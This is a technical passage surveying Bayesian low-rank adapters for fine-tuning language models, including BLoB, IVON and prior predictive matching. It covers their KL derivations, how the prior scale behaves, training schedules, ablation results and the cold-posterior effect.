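Wang and colleagues prove that, with this prior on the full weights,

KL[q(W) ‖ P(W)] = KL[q(A) ‖ P(A)]

The formula on the right involves 32,768 entries per matrix, so training doesn't have to handle the 16.8 million full weights. The paper's proof adds a tiny variance λ to every weight, which makes the covariances invertible, and then lets λ go to zero. A shorter argument is that q(W) and P(W) both come from applying the same map, A → W₀ + BA, to a distribution over A. If the columns of B are linearly independent, this map loses no information about A, so the KL divergence doesn't change.

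The theorem requires the prior covariance to be proportional to BBᵀ for the current B, so a prior with fixed directions would not work. In the two-output example, every draw of the weight change lies along the direction (1, 2). If the prior allowed only changes along (1, 1), the posterior would put nearly all its probability where the prior has none, and the KL would be infinite. The KL would also be infinite for a conventional prior that gave each of the 16.8 million weights an independent variance, because q(W) has no spread in most directions.

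The prior on the full weights changes whenever training updates B. When B is zero, the prior puts all its mass on the pretrained weights W₀. As B grows, the prior spreads out along the columns of B, and a single weight Wᵢⱼ has a standard deviation of σ_p times the Euclidean norm of row i of B. A standard prior is fixed before seeing the data, but here only the centre W₀ and the form of the covariance are fixed, and the fine-tuning data determine the directions and scale through B. B therefore acts as a hyperparameter of the prior on the full weights.

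The equality fails when the columns of B are not linearly independent, as at the start of training, when B is zero. Then q(W) and P(W) are both concentrated on W₀, so the KL between them is zero, while the KL on A is millions of nats. In general, the KL on A is at least as large as the KL on W. BLoB's objective uses the KL on A, so it is still a valid lower bound on the evidence, but it penalizes differences in A that have no effect on the model.

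### Why the ideal optimum does not depend on the prior scale

The scale σ_p looks like a statement about how large the weight changes are likely to be. For BLoB it says nothing of the kind. Pick any positive number c and make these replacements:

- B becomes B/c
- M becomes cM and Ω becomes cΩ
- σ_p becomes cσ_p

The product BA has the same distribution as before, so every prediction is unchanged. The KL for each entry is also unchanged, because it depends only on the ratios μ/σ_p and σ/σ_p. B has no penalty of its own, so rescaling it adds nothing to the loss. Every solution under one prior scale therefore has an equivalent under any other scale, with the same likelihood, KL and predictions. For example, a solution at σ_p = 0.2 corresponds to one at σ_p = 1 with means and standard deviations five times as large in A and entries five times as small in B. The prior on the full weights is also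 the same, because σ_p² BBᵀ does not change.

The argument holds for any KL weight, since the KL does not change. It also extends to a separate scale for each row of A, because each column of B can absorb a different factor, but not to a separate scale for each input feature, because B has no parameter tied to a single input. Weight decay on B would also break the argument, since a smaller B would then have a smaller penalty.

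### Why the prior scale matters in practice

Training runs do not reach the ideal optimum, and the settings that determine where they stop do not rescale with σ_p. BLoB starts the means of A between −0.038 and 0.038 and the standard deviations between 0.00125 and 0.0025, whatever the prior, so the starting KL is about 4.2 nats per entry with σ_p = 0.2 and about 2.9 with σ_p = 0.05. Training also stops after 5,000 steps, and AdamW, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. If σ_p is five times smaller, B would have to grow five times larger to have the same effect, and it may not reach that size before training ends.

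The speed at which the standard deviations grow depends on σ_p as well. BLoB stores each standard deviation as a square, σ = G², and applies the gradient of the KL to G by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of its own. Ignoring the data, and writing η for that learning rate times the KL weight, a standard deviation that starts near zero follows approximately

σ(t) = σ_p · tanh(4ηt / σ_p)

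after t steps. At first it rises by 4η per step, and it levels off at σ_p. Wang and colleagues plotted the case σ_p = 1 with η = 0.0001 and found that it needed about 5,000 steps to converge; the formula gives σ = 0.96 at that point.

They also varied σ_p between 0.05 and 0.25 on Winogrande-small and scaled the KL learning rate in proportion, from 0.0025 to 0.0125. By the formula above, this makes σ/σ_p follow the same curve in every run. For the runs to be equivalent, though, a prior c times as wide would also need initial means and standard deviations c times as large, and the means would have to move c times as fast and B c times as slowly. They don't describe making these changes. If B ends up at a similar size in every run, the noise in the full weights grows roughly in proportion to σ_p, so the sweep mostly varied the amount of noise.

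Wang and colleagues report a tradeoff between accuracy and calibration in the sweep. If the account above is right, a larger σ_p means more noise, which reduces overconfidence but also lowers accuracy somewhat. In practice σ_p behaves like a learning rate, in that it affects the result and needs tuning but does not encode a belief about the task.

Wang and colleagues' hyperparameter table gives σ_p = 0.2, not the 1 of a standard Gaussian prior. The sweep is consistent with this, since the original KL learning rate of 0.01 fits the proportional scaling only at 0.2. Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's hyperparameters from its original implementation, so their experiments presumably used 0.2 too. The choice between 0.2 and 1 would not matter at the ideal optimum, but reimplementing BLoB with σ_p = 1 and no other changes would give a noisier adapter, because the standard deviations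 would keep growing beyond 0.2.

### When both factors are random

According to *BaRA* (2026), Bayesian versions of LoRA differ mainly in which component of the adapter they treat as random. Several methods make both A and B random. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim et al., 2024) replaces AdamW with IVON, an optimiser that fits a diagonal Gaussian posterior as it trains, and places a N(0, v₀) prior on every entry of both matrices. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also makes both matrices random, but uses a more flexible posterior than a Gaussian.

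The rescaling argument changes when both matrices contribute to the KL. Enlarging A and shrinking B by the same factor still leaves BA unchanged, so only the product of their prior scales, σ_A σ_B, affects the optimum. For instance, a scale of 0.2 on both is equivalent to 1 on A and 0.04 on B. The product does express an expectation about the size of the weight changes.

To find that size, take one entry of BA under a prior N(0, σ²) on every entry of both matrices. It is a sum of r independent products. Each product of two such Gaussians has mean zero and variance σ² · σ² = σ⁴, so the entry has variance rσ⁴. Its fourth moment is 9rσ⁸ from the r products on their own plus 3r(r − 1)σ⁸ from pairs of products, which comes to 3r(r + 2)σ⁸. Dividing by the squared variance gives the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are:

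kurtosis = 3 + 6/r

Each weight change in BA has a kurtosis of 9 at rank 1, 3.75 at rank 8 and 3.09 at rank 64, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so the tails are heavier than a Gaussian's, but only slightly at common ranks. The entries of BA are uncorrelated but not independent. Those in the same row or column share factors, so large changes tend to occur together.

Cong and colleagues list the non-Gaussian product as a limitation of their method and of others that randomise both factors, but leave open whether it is a problem in practice. They also report that their results depend on the starting value of the posterior variance, and recommend setting it to the order of magnitude it will have at the end of training.

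The usual multiplier α/r scales the variance by (α/r)², giving

variance of one weight change = α²σ⁴ / r

With α = 16, r = 8 and σ = 1, the variance is 256/8 = 32 and the standard deviation is about 5.7. The table repeats this calculation for smaller prior scales and compares each result with a typical pretrained weight of 0.016.

| Prior scale σ on both A and B | Standard deviation of one weight change | Relative to a typical pretrained weight |
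|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 360 times |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 14 times |
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.9 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.04 times |

A standard normal prior on both factors therefore implies that fine-tuning will replace the pretrained model with noise hundreds of times larger than its weights. A standard normal prior on A alone implies nothing comparable, because the size of the weight change depends on B, which is learned during training. Whether "a standard Gaussian prior" is a harmless convention or an absurd assumption thus depends on which factors it covers.

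*Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation* (Ugan, Pham and Waibel, 2025) used a much tighter prior, with σ = 0.01 on both factors, to adapt Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, to conversations that mix two languages. With ordinary LoRA, 4.1% of the weight changes were smaller than 0.001 in size; with the tight prior, 99.7% were. On the Mandarin–English data, the error rate was 21.2% with the tight prior and 17.8% with ordinary LoRA. However, the average error on unmixed speech in six languages was 11.2% with the tight prior and 62.8% with ordinary LoRA, compared with 11.1% for the unadapted model.

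This experiment shows how a prior can restrain weight changes, but it does not test uncertainty estimates, because Ugan and colleagues predicted with the means alone. B may not have been random in practice. To avoid early instability, they started its standard deviations at e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². With their learning rate of 0.001, an AdamW-type optimiser could raise the logarithm of a standard deviation by at most about 30 in 30,000 steps, so the standard deviation would reach at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

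### Estimating the prior scale before training

If the prior scale on both factors does express an expectation about weight changes, we should be able to check that expectation against data. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, derive a way to do so before fine-tuning. They choose the scale at which adapters drawn from the prior would change the model's predictions by about the amount needed, judging from the training labels.

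Write θ for the variance of one weight change, so θ = α²σ⁴/r. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, let p₀ be the pretrained model's probability of "yes" and g the gradient of that probability with respect to the full weights. For small weight changes, the new probability is approximately p₀ plus the inner product of g with the weight change. Because the entries of the weight change are uncorrelated and share the variance θ, the changes in the probabilities for two questions n and m have covariance

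Cov ≈ θ ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩

No one can observe these changes directly, but the labels carry a trace of them. Let eₙ = yₙ − p₀,ₙ be the residual of question n, where yₙ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A residual combines the probability change that fine-tuning ought to make with random label noise. The noise is independent from one question to the next, so it averages out of the product of two different residuals, and eₙeₘ is θ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩ on average. Fitting this relation by least squares over all pairs of different questions gives

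θ̂ = Σ eₙeₘ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩ / Σ ⟨gₙ, gₘ⟩²

If two questions would pull the weights in similar directions and the pretrained model errs on them in the same direction, the pair raises the estimate θ̂. If the errors show no such pattern, θ̂ is near zero or negative, and when it is negative the method uses the narrowest prior it allows. A single question cannot provide this information, because the mean of a yes-or-no label already determines its spread.

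The estimate converts into a prior precision, λ = 1/σ², by

λ̂ = α / √(θ̂ r)

Suppose the data consist of one pair of questions with residuals of 0.4 and 0.3 and a gradient inner product of 10,000. Then θ̂ = 0.12/10,000 = 0.000012, so the expected weight change has a standard deviation of 0.0035. With α = 16 and r = 8, the precision is about 1,630 and σ is about 0.025. Computing the estimate takes one forward and one backward pass over the training set, using random projections to avoid storing the full gradients. In Kuśmierczyk and colleagues' experiments, this took at most 40 seconds, compared with 30 to 40 minutes for fine-tuning.

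In simulations with a known prior scale, the average estimate was within 6% of the true value. Individual estimates varied by 11% to 17%, mostly because each task provides only one draw of the weight change. The approximation also requires small changes in the model's output. For larger changes, it overstates the effect of the prior, so the method chooses a prior that is too narrow.

#### Results on RoBERTa-large

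Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested the estimate on RoBERTa-large, which is far smaller than Llama-2-7B. They used three sentiment tasks and a news-classification task, with 64 to 4,096 labelled examples. They first trained an ordinary adapter without a prior, then fitted a Gaussian around the trained weights, as in Laplace-LoRA. They used the prior precision only in the second step.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues compared four ways of setting the precision. The MAP baseline sets it so high that the model uses the trained weights alone. The marginal likelihood method uses the precision with the highest approximate evidence after training, and validation search uses the one with the lowest NLL on held-out examples. The fourth method uses the estimate made before training. The table shows test NLL for every method except validation search, with 1,024 labelled examples, a fifth of which were held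 out.

| Task | MAP | Marginal likelihood | Estimated prior | MAP + temperature | Estimated prior + temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 0.747 | 1.034 | 0.395 | 0.314 | 0.307 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 0.574 | 0.475 | 0.218 | 0.200 | 0.188 |
| MR (film reviews) | 0.807 | 0.514 | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.266 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.479 | 0.412 | 0.231 | 0.176 | 0.165 |

The estimated prior had a lower NLL than MAP in all 46 runs and than marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. With 4,096 examples, marginal likelihood had the lower NLL on both film-review tasks. On AG News with 1,024 examples, ECE was 8.4% for MAP, 47.4% for marginal likelihood and 3.4% for the estimated prior. The prior selected by marginal likelihood was far too wide, which left the model severely underconfident.

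The last two columns weaken the case for the method. Plain fine-tuning with a fitted temperature has a lower NLL than the estimated prior alone on all four tasks, and when both have a fitted temperature, their NLLs are nearly equal. Validation search came within 0.003 of the last column on every task. The estimate is most useful when there are too few labeled examples to hold any out. With 64 examples, the held-out set had only 13. The estimated prior alone had an average NLL of 0.40 over the four tasks, and fitting a temperature on those 13 examples raised it to 0.52. Plain fine-tuning with a temperature averaged 0.63.

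#### The rank rule

If the data determine θ, the formula for λ̂ implies that the precision should fall as r^(−1/2) when the rank increases and α stays fixed, so an estimate made at one rank could be rescaled for any other. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues tested this on two tasks at ranks from 4 to 64 and found that the best precision fell much faster, close to r^(−1). On AG News, the estimated precision was 3,340 at rank 4 and 835 at rank 64, while the best values were 2,512 and 158. At rank 64, the NLL was 0.486 with the estimate and 0.300 with the best precision.

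They trace the gap to how Laplace methods make predictions, by approximating the network as a linear function of the adapter weights around their trained values. If ΔA and ΔB are random deviations from the trained factors, the weight change contains two terms with one random factor each, BΔA and ΔBA, and a third with two, ΔBΔA. The linear approximation keeps the first two, whose variance is proportional to 1/(rλ), and drops the third, whose variance is proportional to 1/(rλ²). Holding 1/(rλ) constant gives the r^(−1) rule, and holding 1/(rλ²) constant gives r^(−1/2). A method that samples the weights and runs the full network, as variational adapters do, keeps all three terms. They expect its best precision to fall with r at a rate between these two rates, but have not tested this.

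#### What carries over to variational adapters

These results do not directly test a mean-field variational adapter. BLoB cannot use the estimate in its present form, because its σ_p does not determine the expected size of a weight change. An adapter with a prior on both factors, such as the one IVON trains, could use it. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues argue that their estimate can in principle be combined with any of the posterior approximations, but they ran only the Laplace version.

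In another experiment, closer to the variational case, they applied the prior during training by adding the penalty (λ̂/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where w contains all the adapter weights. The fine-tuned weights alone were then already well calibrated, and the choice of precision after training mattered much less. Selecting the precision by marginal likelihood now gave values close to λ̂ and matched the estimated prior on NLL and calibration. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute the method's earlier failure to its formula, which assumes that training used the prior being evaluated. Accuracy fell on the smallest training sets, where the penalty kept the adapters close to the pretrained model, but changed little with about a thousand examples or more.

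## Getting the training to converge

BLoB trains for only 5,000 steps on the six benchmark tasks, starting with standard deviations about a hundred times smaller than the prior's. In that time, the means have to fit the task and the standard deviations have to grow enough to affect the predictions. Plain Bayes by Backprop often fails at one or both, so Wang and colleagues changed several parts of it.

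### One training step

With a batch of four questions, a BLoB training step runs as follows:

1. For each adapted attention matrix, draw one 8 × 4096 matrix of noise, E, from N(0, 1).
2. For each question, flip the signs of some of the noise entries at random.
3. Run the model on each question with A equal to M plus Ω times that question's noise, entry by entry.
4. Average −log P(correct answer) over the four questions and backpropagate. AdamW uses these gradients to update M, B and the standard deviations.
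5. Compute the gradient of the KL term separately. Plain gradient descent (SGD), with its own learning rate, uses it to update M and the standard deviations.

The sign flips in step 2 are a technique called flipout, and they reduce the correlated gradient errors that shared noise would cause. A fresh noise matrix for each question would do the same, but it would take 32,768 random numbers per question and a separate copy of A. Flipout instead draws one random sign for each row and each column, 4,104 in total. With row signs t and column signs s, the noise in row k and column j becomes tₖ sⱼ Eₖⱼ, and the layer computes

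z = W₀h + B(Mh + t ∘ [(E ∘ Ω)(s ∘ h)])

The sign flips act on the input and output of a single shared matrix, so they add almost no computation. A Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric, so the flips leave the noise distribution and the objective unchanged. For any one entry, two questions get noise of equal size but with independent random signs, so the two values are uncorrelated. In the best case, averaging over four questions divides the variance from the weight noise by four.

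### Faster growth for the standard deviations

A standard deviation must be positive, so implementations train an unrestricted parameter ρ and calculate σ from it. Blundell and colleagues used the softplus function, σ = log(1 + e^ρ). When σ is small, this is almost equal to e^ρ, and the slope of the KL term with respect to ρ is close to −1 however small σ is. At a learning rate of 0.0001, ρ rises by 0.5 in 5,000 steps, which multiplies σ by only about 1.65. A standard deviation that starts at 0.01 ends near 0.016, so the adapter remains almost deterministic.

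BLoB sets σ = G², so the slope of the KL term with respect to G is about −2/G when G is small. That is −20 at σ = 0.01, and the slope is steeper at smaller σ. When Wang and colleagues trained with the KL term alone and a prior scale of 1, the softplus parameterization took nearly 100,000 steps to converge, compared with about 5,000 for the square.

The separate SGD optimiser preserves this advantage because AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which would largely cancel the steeper slope.

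### When the KL term acts

Over one pass through the data, the weights on the KL term should add up to 1. The simplest schedule divides them equally among the M batches. Blundell and colleagues put most of the weight on the first batches, and Wang and colleagues reversed this:

wᵢ = 2ⁱ / (2ᴹ − 1), for i = 0, …, M − 1

The last batch in each cycle carries half of the KL, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so the last ten carry 99.9%. For most of the cycle the adapter fits the training answers, and then a few KL updates at the end raise the standard deviations and shrink the means.

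The number of bursts matters because training stops after 5,000 steps whatever the size of the dataset. With one burst per pass, Winogrande-small would get 31 and BoolQ only two. Wang and colleagues reduce this difference by calculating the cycle length from a rescaled dataset size,

L* = 100 · L₀^(π/8)

where L₀ is the real size. This changes only the timing of the KL updates. The table shows the effect for a batch size of four.

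| Task | Training examples | Rescaled size | Complete KL cycles without rescaling | Complete KL cycles with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 1,265 | 31 | 15 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,120 | 1,576 | 17 | 12 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 | 2,072 | 8 | 9 |
| Winogrande-medium | 2,560 | 2,180 | 7 | 9 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,960 | 2,826 | 4 | 7 |
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 3,637 | 2 | 5 |

The tanh formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the final standard deviations. It ignores the data, but it can include BLoB's prior scale of 0.2, its KL learning rate of 0.01, and the learning-rate schedule, which warms up over 300 steps and then falls linearly to zero. With these settings, the formula gives standard deviations of about 0.18 on Winogrande-small with rescaling and 0.20 without it. On BoolQ it gives about 0.09 with rescaling and 0.025 without it. Rescaling is unnecessary when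 every task gets the same number of passes, and Wang and colleagues left it out of their five-pass experiment.

### Ablation and training cost

Wang and colleagues removed these changes in various combinations and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B again on all six tasks. The table gives test NLL, with predictions averaged over ten weight samples for the Bayesian versions.

| Version | Random matrices | WG-S | ARC-C | ARC-E | WG-M | OBQA | BoolQ |
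|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | None | 3.17 | 2.85 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Bayes by Backprop | A | 1.40 | 2.23 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| BLoB, scaled-down noise in B | A and B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| BLoB | A | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The versions with equal starting noise in A and B are missing from the table because their loss became undefined. Replacing G with G/100 for the matrix B fixed this for BLoB but not for Bayes by Backprop. The repaired BLoB was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than standard BLoB on the four smallest datasets, so a random B has some benefit, but the repaired version had slightly worse NLL on every task.

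Bayes by Backprop trained with only A random, but unreliably. Its accuracy on Winogrande-small averaged 56.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, compared with 69.0% for plain LoRA. It did worse on RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model. On two binary tasks it scored 49.5% and 50.6%, no better than guessing. On two others its accuracy was identical in every run, which suggests it always gave the most common answer. These runs used a software library's default settings, so part of the gap to BLoB may come from tuning.

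The KL schedule and the squared parameterisation seem to depend on each other, since using only one of them with a random A left the NLL on Winogrande-small at 1.96. The ablation does not isolate the effects of flipout or the separate SGD optimiser.

BLoB takes slightly more time and memory to train than plain LoRA. On two NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics cards, 5,000 steps on Winogrande-small took 1,563 seconds with BLoB and 1,399 with LoRA. Training time rose by 10% to 18% across the six tasks, and Wang and colleagues put the increase in peak memory at about 3% to 13%.

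### Does the trained q still maximise the ELBO?

BLoB almost certainly does not converge to the maximum of the ELBO. At that maximum, the gradients of the ELBO's two terms cancel, but BLoB never adds those gradients together. AdamW rescales the likelihood gradient, so counting every training example 100 times would barely change its updates, although it would move the maximum a long way. The learning rates for the two terms therefore set the balance between data and prior.

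The nominal KL weight is also a poor guide to the standard deviations, which end up farther from the prior than the ELBO calls for because training stops early. BLoB averages the likelihood over each batch, and the KL weights add up to 1 over each rescaled cycle. If one optimiser handled the sum of the two terms, this would give the KL about twice its weight under Bayes' rule on Winogrande-small and about ten times on BoolQ, so we would expect the standard deviations to end up closer to the prior than the ELBO calls for.

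By the rough estimates above, if every standard deviation on Winogrande-small reaches 0.18, the KL over the 64 attention adapters is about 22,000 nats, even with every mean at zero. The KL at the optimum is at most 444 to 1,060 nats, by Section 2's argument. On BoolQ, standard deviations of 0.09 give a KL of about 840,000 nats, while a model that guessed on all 9,430 training questions would have a total loss of only about 6,500 nats.

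The data also have limited influence on the standard deviations. AdamW changes each entry of G by at most roughly 0.0001 per step, or about 0.03 over a 316-step cycle on Winogrande-small. That could lower a standard deviation from 0.18 to about 0.15 before the next burst of KL updates raises it again. The trained q is therefore closer to Gaussian noise than to a posterior, and the size of that noise depends mostly on the prior scale, the KL learning rate and the length of training. This noise can still improve predictions, and it reduces calibration error on these tasks.

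### Cold posteriors

Other variational methods depart from Bayes' rule openly, by giving the KL term a weight κ below 1. For the single weight in section 2, with prior N(0, 1) and data sensitivity h, the best variance then changes from 1/(1 + h) to

σ² = 1 / (1 + h/κ)

As *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) shows, this is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power 1/κ, so κ = 0.1 counts every example ten times. The result is a tempered posterior. A cold posterior, in the strict sense, raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature below 1. (This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which divides the logits.) For the same weight, its variance is

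σ² = T / (1 + h)

With κ = T = 0.01 and h = 99, both formulas give a variance of about 0.0001. When the data do not constrain a weight at all (h = 0), the tempered posterior keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1, while the cold posterior shrinks it to 0.1. This difference matters for adapters because h is close to zero for most of their weights. Many papers nevertheless use "cold" for both posteriors.

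#### The 2020 finding

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that the problem extends beyond mean-field methods. They sampled weights from the posterior with stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, which adds noise to the training updates and does not assume that the posterior is Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaging over samples at T = 1 gave worse predictions than one ordinarily trained network. Accuracy and NLL both improved markedly below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average beat the single network. On film-review sentiment, the best temperatures were roughly between 0.01 and 0.2.

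If the model and the computation were right, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data drawn from the prior. They also found KL weights below 1 throughout earlier variational work, from 1/2 down to 0.00001, and knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

#### Explanations

Later researchers looked for the fault in the data, the likelihood, the prior and the approximation. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) review their explanations in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*.

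One explanation for cold posteriors is data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, such as mirror images, and so makes it unclear how much evidence the data provide. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that augmentation accounted for most of the effect in their experiments. Seth Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect could persist even when the Bayesian model treated augmentation properly. Augmentation cannot explain cold posteriors in the adapter experiments here, which train on unaltered questions.

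Another explanation is that the likelihood is wrong because people curate benchmark datasets. If they discard ambiguous examples, each remaining label is stronger evidence than the standard likelihood assumes, and counting it several times partly corrects for this. The same could apply to multiple-choice questions with carefully checked answers.

The prior may also be a cause. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues reported in 2022 that priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian improved predictions and weakened the effect when they used Monte Carlo sampling. However, the choice of prior made little difference with mean-field methods.

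Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proposed an explanation specific to mean-field methods, which holds even when the prior and the likelihood are correct. In the example from section 2, the posterior over two weights has standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the best mean-field q gives each weight a variance of 0.19. Two kinds of input to a linear model show how this affects predictions.

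| Input direction | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1)/√2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 1.90 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

The exact posterior is narrow along the first direction because the training inputs lie along it. The mean-field q is therefore overconfident on unfamiliar inputs but underconfident on familiar ones, even though its standard deviations for the individual weights are too small. Odgers and colleagues prove for linear regression that mean-field inference overestimates the average predictive variance on the training inputs. They also prove that the ratios in the last column always average 1 over the posterior's principal directions.

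A temperature of 0.53 makes the prediction in the first row exactly right, but it also lowers the mean-field variance in the second row to 0.10, when the correct value is 1.90. Cooling thus improves predictions on familiar inputs and worsens them on unfamiliar ones. In Odgers and colleagues' experiments, the best temperature for inputs unlike the training data was often above 1.

The error grows with the number of weights. When all the inputs lie along one direction that involves every weight equally, the mean-field variance tends to the prior's variance as weights are added, as if there had been no training data. The two were nearly indistinguishable with 1,024 weights. There is less evidence outside linear regression. In one small experiment by Odgers and colleagues, a network 512 units wide had much wider uncertainty bands than one 16 units wide on the same data. They also cite Coker and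 colleagues' finding that wide mean-field networks revert to the prior's predictions, and a 2019 study by Andrew Foong and colleagues in which mean-field networks were overconfident on some inputs unlike the training data. An adapter has millions of weights and often only a few hundred training examples, so this explanation probably applies to it, but the proofs do not cover it.

Tempering does not fix every problem with the mean-field objective either. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering* studies a linear network that multiplies two random matrices, as an adapter with two random factors does. Under its assumptions, at most one hidden unit has nonzero means at the best q, whatever the KL weight. This is the overpruning that Trippe and Turner observed. An adapter sits inside a nonlinear network, so the theorem does not apply directly.

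#### The 2026 comparison

Cheng and colleagues also compared the choice of prior with the choice of inference method in their own experiments. They trained image classifiers on three standard datasets with four families of prior (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. They left out data augmentation to keep its effect separate from the others. The choice of method made a much larger difference than the choice of prior, and within each method the accuracy curves for the four priors nearly coincided. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, both mean-field, needed temperatures far below 1, while methods that train several interacting copies of the network were less sensitive to temperature. Even at their best temperatures, the two mean-field methods had the weakest results overall.

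Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method and tuning the temperature on validation data before working on the family of prior. They kept the scale of each prior fixed, so their result does not conflict with the large effect of prior scale on adapters described in the previous section. They trained small image classifiers from scratch, and they selected settings by accuracy, which may disadvantage methods whose strength is calibration.

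### IVON

To train adapters with both A and B random, Cong and colleagues used IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), an optimiser that fits the same kind of Gaussian by a different method. Shen, Daheim and colleagues had earlier used it to train GPT-2 and image classifiers from scratch (*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, 2024), and it matched or outperformed Adam with nearly the same amount of computation.

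IVON obtains the variances from a quantity that the optimiser needs anyway. AdamW scales the update for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. IVON scales it by an estimate of h, which here is the curvature of the average loss per example, or how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes. One step, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) outlines it, goes as follows:

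1. Draw every adapter weight from its Gaussian, θ = m + √v · ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at θ, as in ordinary training.
3. Estimate the curvature from the same gradient as ĥ = g · ε/√v.
4. Move the running average h slightly towards ĥ, with a correction that keeps it positive.
5. Update the mean m with the averaged gradient divided by h + δ, where δ is the weight decay.
6. Set the variance to v = 1/(λ(h + δ)).

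Step 3 works because a steeply curved loss has very different gradients on either side of the mean. For example, the function a² from section 2 has a curvature of 2 everywhere. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a draw of ε = 0.8 gives a gradient of 2.8 and a curvature estimate of 4.48, while a draw of ε = −0.8 gives a gradient of 1.2 and an estimate of −1.92. The estimates average 2 over many draws, but single estimates are noisy and can be negative, which would make the variance meaningless without the correction in step 4.

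#### The role of λ

IVON minimises the average loss under q plus 1/λ times the KL divergence from a prior N(0, v₀). Near the minimum, the best variance for one weight is

v = 1 / (λh + 1/v₀)

which is the formula in step 6 with δ = 1/(λv₀). If λ equals the number of training examples N, this is the ordinary ELBO. A larger λ has the same effect as a larger dataset and corresponds to a KL weight of N/λ. If v₀ stays fixed as λ grows, the posterior is tempered. If δ stays fixed, the prior narrows too and the posterior is cold in the strict sense.

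In practice λ is far larger than N. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with λ = 500,000 on the two ARC tasks and Winogrande-small, and λ = 1,000,000 on the other three tasks. These settings count each question about 780 times on Winogrande-small and about 106 times on BoolQ, which gives KL weights of roughly 0.001 and 0.009. *BaLoRA* instead reduces the KL term by dividing it by the number of entries in the matrix and by the term's largest possible value.

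The large λ is probably what allows IVON to randomise B as well. Cong and colleagues started h at 0.005, which gives an initial standard deviation of about 0.02 when λ = 500,000. With this noise in both factors, each full weight varies by about 0.003, while a typical pretrained weight is about 0.016 in size. If λ were 640, the true number of examples, the same starting h would give a standard deviation of 0.56. Each full weight would then vary by about 1.8, which would overwhelm the pretrained model. In their 2024 paper, Cong and colleagues advise setting λ as small as possible while keeping training stable.

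The starting value of h also matters because the running average moves slowly. In the 2024 experiments, each step kept 99.999% of the old value. Ignoring the positivity correction, the starting value still makes up about 90% of the average after 10,000 steps. In the 2025 experiments on the six tasks, each step kept 99.98% and training lasted 5,000 steps, so the starting value makes up about 37% of the final average. The final variances therefore depend partly on the starting value the researcher chose, which helps explain why Cong and colleagues found that results depended on the starting variance.

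#### Cost and pruning

IVON adds less to the training time than BLoB. In the 2025 paper's timing test, the forward and backward passes took 167 milliseconds per step, drawing the weights took 1.0 milliseconds and the optimiser update took 0.5 milliseconds. In the 2024 test on Llama-2-7B, the extra time was also under 1%. IVON needs no separate optimiser for the KL term and no flipout. Switching from AdamW takes a few lines of code, but λ and the starting h need tuning.

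Cong and colleagues' 2025 paper also uses the variances to prune the adapters. After training, they set the 10% of weights with the largest variance in each adapter matrix to zero. By the formula for v, these weights have the smallest estimated curvature, so removing them should hardly change the training loss. It also stops the noisiest weights from disturbing the model when it samples from q. Cong and colleagues tested pruning levels from 0% to 50% on the six tasks. Pruning a small share clearly improved calibration, with little loss of accuracy and sometimes a slight gain. Pruning the most uncertain weights also consistently gave better accuracy and likelihood than pruning the same number at random, so the variances carry information about which weights matter.

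Pruning made a large difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, whether the model used the posterior means or sampled weights. The comparisons of IVON with other methods on the six tasks use 10% pruning by default, so they measure the combined effect of IVON and pruning.

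## From sampled weights to a predicted probability

Wang and colleagues turn a trained BLoB adapter into a prediction for one test question as follows:

1. Draw every entry of every A from its Gaussian, A = M + Ω ∘ ε.
2. Run the question through the model with the adapters BA and take the logits of the answer options.
3. Apply the softmax function to get one set of probabilities.
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are N sets, and average them.

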